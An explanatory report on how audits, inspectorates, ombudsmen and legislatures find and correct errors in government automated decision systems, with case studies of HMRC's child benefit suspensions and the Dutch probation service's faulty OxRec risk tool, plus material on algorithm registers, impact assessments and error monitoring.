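# From Audit Finding to Correction: How Governments Learn That Their Automated Decisions Are Wrong, and How Quickly They Fix Them

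## From an audit finding to a changed decision: the steps and who holds the power

An automated decision system is software that makes a public body's decisions about people or helps officials make them. Tax and welfare agencies use such systems to choose which claims to investigate, probation services use them to estimate the risk of reoffending, and education authorities have used them to set exam grades. The software may be a one-line formula or a model that has learned its rules from past cases. When a system turns out to be wrong, someone has to notice the fault and tell whoever has the power to change the system, who then has to act. The number of people harmed depends heavily on how long this takes.

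Governments define automated decisions differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that replace or assist an official's judgment at any stage of a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that only produce a fraud score or a summary for an officer to read before deciding. The guide excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. That exclusion is too broad for a study of errors, because arithmetic can also go wrong on a large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts by averaging a person's annual income over the year, used no machine-learning model.

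### One fault, thousands of cases

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Families who move abroad generally lose the right to it, and many do not tell HMRC they have left. In August 2025 HMRC began a large exercise to find them using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office matched claimants against data that airlines send before departure and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then opened enquiries, suspended payments immediately and wrote to ask for proof of residence. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, counted 23,794 suspended claims in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect.

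Airline data of this kind record an intention to travel, so they can show a departure for someone who cancelled at the last minute, or no return for someone who flew out and came home by ferry. HMRC knew this, and in a 2024 pilot experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs of a continuing job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. In May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved that check to the end of the process, because the temporary staff now assigned to the work lacked the experience to do it. The matching also reached back five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and discovered only after the rollout had begun. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023, stayed at home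 because of a serious illness, and received HMRC's letter two years later.

A missing check in the software, or in the procedure around it, affects every case that passes through, whereas an official who misreads a file makes one mistake. The missing check also tends to affect the same kind of person each time. Residents of Northern Ireland, for example, often fly out from one side of the Irish border and come home across the other. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, of whom 744, or 90%, proved eligible.

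HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, since staff took each decision to suspend. By the Canadian test that would not matter. Data matching presented to an officer counts as partial automation, whoever makes the final decision. (Canada's own revenue agency, as it happens, is exempt from the directive.)

### Who finds faults, and who can change the system

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than the team that runs it. A finding is a documented conclusion that the system is wrong, unlawful, unfair or badly controlled. People other than auditors also produce findings, and their powers differ a good deal.

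| Finder | What sets it to work | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The agency's management, or a yearly plan | Recommend to the agency's leadership, usually in private |
| Supreme audit institution, the national auditor that reports to the legislature | Its own choice of topic, or a request from legislators | Publish and recommend |
| Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies | Complaints, or its own initiative | Publish and recommend |
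| Inspectorate | Its duty to supervise one sector, such as justice or schools | Publish and recommend; in some sectors, order |
| Data protection authority | Complaints, or its own initiative | Publish; under EU law, also order a body to change or stop its use of personal data |
| Researchers | Public data, or access that the agency grants | Publish |
| Journalists | Tips, documents and affected people | Publish |
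| Court | A case that someone brings | Annul a decision, or rule a system unlawful |

The power to change or stop a system belongs to the body with authority, which may be an agency head, a minister, a local council, a legislature, a regulator or a court. Courts and data protection authorities can establish a fault and order an end to it, but most bodies that find faults cannot order anything to change. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described the usual route in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Ombudsmen and audit chambers expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their suggestions. Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

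There are good reasons for this division. An auditor who ordered a redesign one year would be auditing its own choice the next. Stopping a system is also a decision about policy and money, for which ministers, unlike auditors, answer to voters. HMRC, for example, expected its travel-data exercise to save £366 million over five years. And an agency knows better than an outsider what else will break when it switches a system off. The drawback is that a correct finding can wait months for a decision from people who have no duty to agree with it.

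In an Australian example from October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined a digital tool that assesses older people for care and found that assessors could not change its results even when they thought them clinically inappropriate. The ombudsman could urge the government to allow a human override. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

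In the child benefit case, the formal findings came after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries. Claimants, journalists and members of parliament began complaining in mid-October 2025, and HMRC stopped at the end of that month. Its internal auditors reported in December. The National Audit Office published its report in June 2026, almost eight months after the stop, and its recommendations were for future exercises of the same kind. Ten weeks later, Marks wrote that HMRC intended to implement all of them. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, has also opened an inquiry.

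### Four delays and a formula

Correction time runs from the start of a fault to the day the system stops producing it. It has four parts:

- Detection delay lasts from the first wrong decision until someone has grounds to conclude that the system is at fault.
- Reporting delay lasts until that conclusion reaches a body with authority.
- Decision delay lasts until that body orders a change or a stop.
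- Implementation delay lasts until the order takes effect in the live system.

The next step is remediation, finding the people already wrongly affected and correcting their cases. Slow remediation prolongs the harm to those people but does not increase how many are harmed, so correction time does not include it.

The size of the damage follows from a simple product:

people wrongly affected = decisions per month × error rate × months of correction time

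Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 5% of them wrong. That is 500 wrong decisions a month, which affect 12,000 people over 24 months. Suppose also that the 24 months divide as follows.

| Delay | Months | People wrongly affected meanwhile | People spared by halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Reporting | 3 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Decision | 6 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
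| Implementation | 3 | 1,500 | 750 |

Each month of delay removed spares 500 people, whichever step it comes from. Halving the longest delay spares the most people, but other delays may be cheaper to shorten. Earlier detection may need staff, data and regular tests, whereas a rule that findings go straight to the minister costs very little.

HMRC's correction was quick by this measure. The rollout began at the start of August, and HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act, so detection took about ten weeks. Reporting took almost no time, because claimants were telephoning the body that could stop the exercise. The decision and its implementation together took about two weeks, counting to the end of October, when new enquiries ceased. By then HMRC had also begun a simplified payroll check on the open cases, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. Remediation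 has taken longer. HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, and about 100 enquiries were still open in late July 2026.

The case also shows that the formula is too simple, because it assumes a steady flow of decisions and agencies often start small and scale up. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, and 9,839 in the two weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, just as the problem was becoming clear. If the overall share of eligible claimants was the same in those two weeks, stopping two weeks sooner would have spared about 5,800 eligible families. For a growing system, one should calculate each month separately, using its own volume and error rate, and then add up the results. The last months before the stop will often add the most to the total.

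The error rate is harder to establish than the volume. When HMRC apologised in the autumn, it had confirmed about 15% of the suspended claimants as eligible, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. By late July 2026, Marks reported about 14,400 eligible claimants among 23,700 closed cases, or 61%. An agency that waits for a firm error rate before it acts may therefore be looking at a figure far below the true one. Even the later figure could be too high, because HMRC had let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought it likely that this lowered the standard of evidence. It could also be too low, because the process ended payments to people who did not reply within a month, some of whom may have been eligible. Between March and July, the count of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 to 9,300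 as HMRC reconsidered contested cases.

The formula gives the number of people harmed only if each decision concerns a different person. A system that recalculates the same benefit every month may harm fewer people, but harm each of them many times.

### Explaining oneself to someone who matters

For Bovens, accountability is a relationship with two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must account for what it has done and give its reasons, the forum can question it and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, less formally, the press. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can count as a consequence, even without a legal penalty. Publication alone, such as listing every government algorithm on a website, does not meet the definition, because it obliges nobody in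 particular to read, question or judge.

Much of the research on algorithms has adopted this model, and the child benefit case is a fair test of it. Bovens warned of the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who in a large organisation contributed what. HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was in charge of the exercise, and the staff who moved the payroll check felt empowered to do so at working level. The Home Office supplied the matches. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the data afterwards. For such cases Bovens describes a hierarchical strategy, in which the forum calls the head of the organisation to account and leaves the organisation to settle matters internally. The Treasury Committee took this approach, dealing with the chief executive, who apologised and reported back with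 figures.

Automation makes it harder for officials to explain their decisions, and harder for a hierarchy to fix the problem. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public servant who ranks job applicants with rating software. She is poorly trained, has little time, and does not know that the tool is unsuited to the job she is filling. She gives her reasons truthfully when asked, but they are bad reasons. The managers who pushed her to use the tool and the firm that built it may not owe the rejected applicant any explanation. Loi and Spielkamp see auditors as a partial remedy because they give the public an indirect way to get answers that the official cannot provide.

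Auditors depend on records. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping around AI, points out that any record can support accountability in Bovens's sense if it helps an organisation give an account to a forum. HMRC lacked the records to tell the National Audit Office how many claimants had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, or how long it took, on average, to restore a payment.

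Bovens's pair of actor and forum has no fixed place for the people the system has harmed. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, often with courts as the arbiter, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, belong in the forum itself. Including them may be more than a formality, since claimants' calls reached HMRC months before any official forum had finished its work.

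The model's definition of accountability also leaves out speed, and this gap matters more for correction time. If a minister explains, answers questions and accepts a reprimand three years after the first warning, the relationship still qualifies as accountability.

### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways a legislature learns that something is wrong, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of the US Congress and their staff, still uses the distinction. In a police patrol, Congress takes the initiative and examines a sample of what agencies do, as in the yearly budget hearings. With fire alarms, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse an agency and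 seek a remedy. The manual's example of a fire alarm is the response in 2014 to long waiting times at veterans' hospitals, which the press and an inspector general had revealed. Fire alarms take less effort from a legislature, because other people do most of the watching and the legislature can concentrate on known problems.

People affected by a fault in an automated system can alert the agency when the harm is visible and soon felt. A parent whose child benefit stops will notice within weeks, but HMRC still nearly missed the signal. Calls rose from 8% of active enquiries in the week of 22 September to 13% the following week, but HMRC had expected more calls as the exercise grew. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise, which is unsurprising because the suspended claims involved only about a third of one percent of the families receiving it.

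Other faults go unreported. People don't complain when they are paid too much. A person given too high a risk score, for example by OxRec, the Dutch probation service's tool for estimating reoffending, may have no way of knowing that the score is wrong. People who lack the time, the language or the confidence to dispute a letter may lose money without complaining. A legislature that relies on complaints will therefore hear about stopped payments early and about faulty scores late or never.

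Patrols can find these quieter faults if someone measures the right thing. HMRC monitored its exercise by counting compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but it had no direct measure of what happened to eligible claimants. The board that had approved the data sharing expected agencies to tell it of major changes between a pilot and the full rollout. HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter and had not done so. The board has since introduced a yearly check in which agencies must declare such changes.

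## A dated example: the Dutch probation service's risk algorithm

OxRec, the Dutch probation service's risk tool, gave wrong risk scores for more than seven years before anyone reported the problem. Official documents give dates for most of the steps between the tool's launch and the day the service stopped using it.

The probation service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people. A probation officer gathers information about the person, such as their housing, work and addiction, then answers 13 multiple-choice questions. OxRec uses the answers to estimate the chance that the person will commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one year and within two. It also assigns a risk category. For reoffending of any kind, a two-year chance below 30% is low, 30% to 49% is medium, and 50% or more is high. For violent reoffending,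 the limits are 10% and 30%. Officers may depart from the result if they give reasons. They used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). Their final judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases.

Researchers at the University of Oxford built the model in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. At the probation service's request, they tested it on 15,401 Dutch cases and found that it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they lowered everyone's result by the same factor. The service began using this version in April 2018, the start date listed under *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

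### Swapped formulas and a wrong number

The inspectorate read the source code, the design documents and the version history. It found three faults that had been in the software since the launch.

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The software swapped the two, which made the estimates too high for people who had not been detained and too low for those who had. It also classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, the software applied the correct formula to these people, so the second fault did no harm while the first remained.

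The third fault was a wrong weight. OxRec adds up a weight for each answer and puts the total into the formula. For general reoffending, the software gave a drug problem a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. OxRec is based on a Cox regression, a type of statistical model in which the weights act as exponents. The software therefore multiplied the rate of reoffending for a person with a drug problem by about 1.67 instead of e^0.571, or about 1.77. Someone with a drug problem and a correct two-year probability of exactly 30% belonged in the medium category. This fault alone would have lowered that probability to roughly 28.6%, which is in the low category.

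To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate calculated the result for each of the 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, once as the developers had intended and once as the service's software did.

| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The swapped formulas put about 21% of combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. The share was smaller for violent reoffending because the two formulas differ less there.

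These are shares of possible combinations, not of people. A rare combination counts as much as a common one, so the share of real suspects and offenders in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21%. The inspectorate did not check real cases. It nevertheless wrote in its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that the error affected about a quarter of the recommendations, and a member of parliament repeated that figure in a question to the government.

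The 21% also includes errors from leaving out two factors in the original model, migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch version omits migration background to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. Instead, it gives everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. It omits severe mental illness for lack of data and treats everyone as free of it, so its estimates are too low for people with conditions such as psychosis. The simulation counted both omissions as errors, so correcting the code alone might leave part of the 21% in place. The state secretary's letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), nevertheless attributes the whole figure to faults in the implementation.

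### A check that needed one invented person

The developers had published the formula and its weights in a freely available article. A programmer who compared the code with the article would have seen a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. Testing the software with a single invented person who had never been in detention would have revealed the swap. The tester could have calculated that person's probability by hand from the article and compared it with the software's result for the same answers. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch such errors.

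The code was not public, but outsiders could have checked the results. According to the Algorithm Register, OxRec's results appear in an appendix to the advisory report, which goes to the suspect or offender, the prosecutor and the judge. A defence lawyer who knew the 13 answers could have recalculated the client's score. The inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, so there were many opportunities to check.

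Officers would have had little reason to suspect an error in their daily work. A result of 34% looks as plausible as the correct 39%. Officers could not see the weights, and they often do not learn whether the people they assess reoffend. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to question the score. The study on Dutch data before the launch could not reveal the faults either, because it used old records to test the formula and did not test the service's own software.

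The service did receive a warning in 2020, about a different problem. Gijs van Dijck, a professor who had studied the tool, argued that one of its inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could be a proxy for ethnicity. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and in August 2020 the responsible minister told parliament that the score reflected socio-economic status. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, neither explained why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity, and the service took no steps in the following five years to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

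The service had also argued that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect weakens the case for keeping it. Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a likely proxy for ethnicity is acceptable only under strict conditions, one of which is that it substantially improves the predictions. In February 2026 the state secretary promised an investigation into whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. This delay of more than five years was not due to slow reporting, because the criticism had reached a minister within months.

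### Seven years to detect, seven months to pause

For the software faults, the dates are clear enough to measure most of the correction time.

| Delay | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and reporting | April 2018 to July 2025 | 7 years 3 months |
| Decision and implementation: repair of the swapped formulas | July 2025 to autumn 2025 | About 2 to 5 months |
| Decision and implementation: pause of the whole tool | July 2025 to 12 February 2026 | 7 months |

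The inspectorate began its study in January 2025 and reported its findings to the boards of the three probation organisations in July, so reporting took six months at most and probably much less. Those boards had the power to stop the tool. Waiting for the final report in December would have added five months. The published papers do not give the date the boards decided to pause the tool, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from making that decision and how much from carrying it out.

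If officers used OxRec at the 2023–24 rate throughout, they ran it about 340,000 times between April 2018 and the pause. Only about 25,000 of those assessments came after July 2025. Testing the tool properly before launch would therefore have prevented far more wrong scores than stopping it immediately in July 2025.

Van Bruggen (2026) confirmed in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the inspectorate had informed both the service and the ministry in mid-2025. Members of parliament did not receive the report until 12 February 2026, the day of the pause. The later pages of the accompanying letter are dated 19 December 2025, which suggests that a draft existed eight weeks earlier. One member submitted questions on 13 February and another on 16 February. Claudia van Bruggen, who had meanwhile taken over as state secretary, answered both within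 three weeks, on 4 March.

### Stopping at once or preparing first

The inspectorate considered it logical to repair all the software faults as soon as possible and, if that could not be done soon, to suspend OxRec temporarily. It added that it had not studied the consequences of a suspension, which the service expected to be very damaging to its operations.

When asked why the service had not stopped earlier, Van Bruggen said that a pause affected the daily work of many officers. The service first had to make new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice, and a responsible pause had not seemed possible before 12 February.

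There are good arguments for preparing. OxRec was a compulsory part of every advisory report, and prosecutors, courts and the prison service needed to know what would replace it. A flawed score may also be better than none. In the simulation, the faulty software still put most combinations in the right category, and officers working without it make mistakes too. The service cites research showing that professional judgement works better with an instrument than alone. But that research supports using a tool that works as designed, and provides little evidence for using one with its formulas swapped.

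The replacement was also largely existing practice. During the pause, officers still make the structured assessment they had always completed before using OxRec, and a second officer or a peer review checks the quality. Van Bruggen did not explain which of the new arrangements took seven months.

An internal note of 5 February, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), gave 12 February as the date for both the publication and the pause, and warned the state secretary to expect political attention. The publication date may have determined when the pause began. The ministry may also have held back the report until the service was ready, in which case the preparation delayed both the pause and the moment the public learned of the faults.

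Between July and February the service could also have warned officers and courts to treat the scores with caution, which would have required no new way of working. Neither the letter nor Van Bruggen's answers mention such a warning. The service repaired the swap in the autumn. After that repair, people detained for less than six months would receive the formula for people who had not been detained, and their estimates would be too low, unless the programmers corrected that fault at the same time. The letter refers to several adjustments without listing them, and promises a full check of the software before OxRec returns.

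A few weeks to brief staff and arrange second readers would be easy to defend, but seven months is much harder to justify when the fallback was so close to normal practice and the scores could influence decisions about people's liberty. HMRC's two-week stop is not quite a fair comparison, because HMRC only had to stop opening enquiries, while the probation service had to keep advising courts.

### Past advice and the promised update

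Both state secretaries said that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the officers' advice, let alone the courts' decisions. They argued that the advice always rested on a human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards.

This makes certainty unlikely, but the service could still search for affected people. The inspectorate noted that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. If those data include the officers' answers, the service could recalculate the old scores and list the people whose category changes. The list would show which files to reread first, starting with those of people still in prison or under supervision, though it would not prove that any advice was wrong.

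In her other set of answers, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), Van Bruggen said that no one had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of the algorithms, and referred to the earlier letter. Without a recalculation, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

The inspectorate had recommended progress reports every six months. The ministry replied in its letter that it expected to update parliament once, in autumn 2026. Van Bruggen later said the update would also cover the effects of any changes on public safety. A brief search of parliamentary papers and news up to 2 December 2026 found neither the update nor any report that OxRec was back in use.

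The ministry intends to bring the tool back once the service has made all the improvements. It is unclear which rules will then apply. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, with most obligations starting in August 2030. The service, however, had maintained that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool as an example to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. An entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed on 16 February 2026, four days after the pause, lists OxRec as "in development" and a new validation on Dutch data as under way.

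## Knowing that a system exists and noticing that it fails

OxRec's coding faults went unnoticed for more than seven years, although the tool was no secret. Detection can be slow because people outside an agency do not know that it uses a system, or because the agency does not measure whether the results are right. Governments have addressed the first problem with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the automated systems they use, and with algorithmic impact assessments, which estimate a system's likely effects, usually before officials start using it. The second problem calls for monitoring, in which the agency logs what the system does, measures its errors, and decides in advance how bad a result must be before someone has to report it.

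### How much the registers cover

Canada's federal government published its first AI Register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems from 42 organisations, in a government with more than 200 departments and agencies. Officials compiled the register from existing material such as impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*), so a system that nobody had asked about could easily be missing. The register also leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

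Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an independent collection, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

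In December 2025, British government departments finished publishing records for every in-scope tool they had identified by that March. The records did not cover the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments, or tools adopted since March. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the records as a full picture of how central government services use data and algorithms. Two months later, Ian Murray, a technology minister, told a member of parliament that no single mechanism counts all the AI tools in use (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

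The British standard is government policy, not law. Murray said that before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. It applies this check only to spending requests that officials have marked for closer control, and a team that answers "no" must explain why, but its request is not automatically rejected.

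US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. These totals are a poor guide to which country automates more. In Canada, 86% of the listed systems are for government employees, including chatbots and legal research tools that would mostly fall outside the British standard. The Dutch register can be more informative about a single system. Its entry for OxRec, for example, includes where outsiders can find the scores.

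A register can also miss systems that fall outside its definitions. Since 2018 Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications into short summaries so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals are generic. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool and not AI, and the register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently. A register could have omitted Robodebt's averaging formula for the same reason. A legislature that wants to find faults needs a list of everything that shapes decisions about people, whatever the technology.

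### What the Canadian entries leave out

Das and colleagues read all 409 entries, sorted the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, and noted what was missing. The framework covers the data and predictions a system uses, the procedures and training around it, and the judgement left to officials. About 21% of the systems use personal information, and the entries for another 24% do not specify the data. Many entries describe tasks in which mistakes are inevitable, such as classifying documents, but do not mention errors. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the results.

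The border agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 system flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register, but its entry contains almost no information about how officers check a match before acting on it.

The study's counts are more reliable than its categories. One researcher sorted the entries first, the team settled doubtful cases by discussion, and nobody calculated how often two people sorting independently would agree. An agency may also train its staff thoroughly without mentioning it in the register.

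Legislators can best use the entries to identify whom to question. The entries give the responsible organisation, the developer, the purpose and the status of each system. With that information, a legislator can ask how many decisions the system affects each month, who last measured its errors and what they found. Ministers may prefer to answer by pointing to the public register itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, suggested this reply to a question about responsible AI.

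Under the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, a second version of the register is to add information on quality assurance, measures of success, and steps to identify and reduce bias. The government's deadline is the end of 2026, and in June it reported that the draft was on schedule. The latest measured error rate and the date it was measured would still be more useful than a description of how an agency assures quality.

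### Scoring a system before it starts

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact) to Level IV (above 75%, very high impact).

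Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 60 points for safeguards, the department reaches the 80% mark, its risk score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. The difference has practical consequences. In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needed the approval of the department's most senior official, and a human had to make the final decision in each case. Level II required neither. (The government amended the directive in June 2025.)

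The department answers the questions about its own system. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should select the option with the lowest score, so on questions about risk it can get a lower score by knowing less. There is some protection from Level II upwards, where outside experts must review the system and the department must publish the review or a summary.

Publication appears patchy. Das and colleagues cite a count by researchers at Western University in Ontario, who found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. An outsider who discovers a tool will therefore rarely find an assessment of it. The figure does not measure how often departments break the rules, because some of the tools may fall outside the directive, which covers only federal systems developed or bought after April 2020.

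Departments must complete the questionnaire during design and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Even a conscientious assessment is limited because it covers whether a department has a process for testing but doesn't include running the tests. OxRec's developers could have answered such questions well and still released the tool with the swapped formulas.

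### A well-documented visa system

One Canadian system has both a published assessment and a published expert review. The immigration department uses it to sort temporary visa applications from abroad by complexity. In some straightforward cases, the system decides that the applicant is eligible, and an officer then checks for other grounds for refusal, such as security. The system never refuses an application. Officers do not see its rules or its analysis of a case, to keep these from influencing their decisions.

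*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with what applicants say online. The assessment rates the system as Level II overall but its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation, and most of the bias tests, audit trails and change logs the assessment mentions are not public. The National Research Council's expert review describes the model as a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no splits that a person can follow, and endorses retraining it every three months. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

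To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5% of the posts, concerned temporary visas. Applicants compared bank balances to guess how much money was enough, asked whether holding a US visa would speed things up, and used one another's waiting times to predict their own. One pregnant woman had applied for visas for her parents and needed her parents there before the birth.

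These posts cannot show that the sorting system makes mistakes, because forum users are not a representative sample, they cannot see how the system sorted them, and officers make all the refusals. The posts do point to a harm that the assessment hardly measures. A system that only approves people can still disadvantage those it leaves in the slower queue, and they have no refusal to appeal while they wait. The assessment covers bias testing by gender but has little on nationality. To detect this harm, the department would need to track, for each nationality, the share of applications the system approves and how many days the rest wait.

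### What to log and what to measure

An agency can calculate such figures only if it has kept the right records. For each case, the log should hold the date, the software version, the data used, the system's result, the official's decision and the outcome of any complaint or appeal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive told departments to monitor results on a schedule but set no error rate at which they had to act. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and officials' overrides of the system, and to use these records to correct problems. The law firm DLA Piper likewise advises organisations to analyse overrides for patterns.

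Overrides are an early signal that is easy to collect, but a weak one. Dutch probation officers' final judgement differed from OxRec's result in 22% of cases, yet this did not lead anyone to the faults. A sudden change in the share of overrides is more informative, especially just after a software update.

The error rate is the most direct measure, but calculating it requires someone to establish the right answer. One method is to draw a random sample of cases each month and have experienced officials decide them again without seeing the software's result. The sample must include people the system did not flag, because otherwise the agency learns nothing about the cases the system misses. The agency cannot check a prediction until the outcome is known. For a two-year forecast of reoffending, that means waiting two years, and until then the agency depends on the kind of software tests that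 OxRec lacked.

An error rate also needs a stated denominator. In HMRC's child benefit exercise, about 61% of the closed enquiries concerned people who were eligible after all. Those people were about 0.2% of all families receiving child benefit. Both figures are correct, and an agency that can choose between them afterwards will be tempted to report the lower one.

Differences in error rates between groups can reveal a fault that barely changes the overall rate. If a system wrongly flags 12% of a group that makes up one-twentieth of cases and 4% of everyone else, the overall rate is only 4.4%. To measure the difference directly, the agency must know who belongs to the group, and it may not hold data on ethnicity or disability. If it doesn't, it can compare districts or use a survey, though the results will be less precise.

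Most agencies already count their overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions are appealed and 80 are reversed. The overturn rate is 40%, but only 0.8% of all decisions are known to be wrong, and the true share could be much higher if many people with good cases never appeal. The overturn rate is therefore better for detecting that something has changed than for measuring how many decisions are wrong. Because appeals take months, it also shows changes late.

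### How many cases it takes

Small differences take a long time to establish. Suppose an agency suspects that its system wrongly flags 6% of the cases in one group and 4% in another. By convention, a statistical test uses a 5% significance level, which means that if the two groups really had the same rate, the test would still report a difference 5% of the time. A common choice for the test's power is 80%, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

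n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.06 and 0.04, this comes to about 1,860. An agency that checks 300 cases per group each month needs just over six months. The required number rises steeply as the gap narrows.

| Wrongful-flag rates | Cases needed per group | Time at 300 per group a month |
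|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 550 | Just under 2 months |
| 6% and 4% | 1,860 | Just over 6 months |
| 5% and 4% | 6,740 | More than 22 months |

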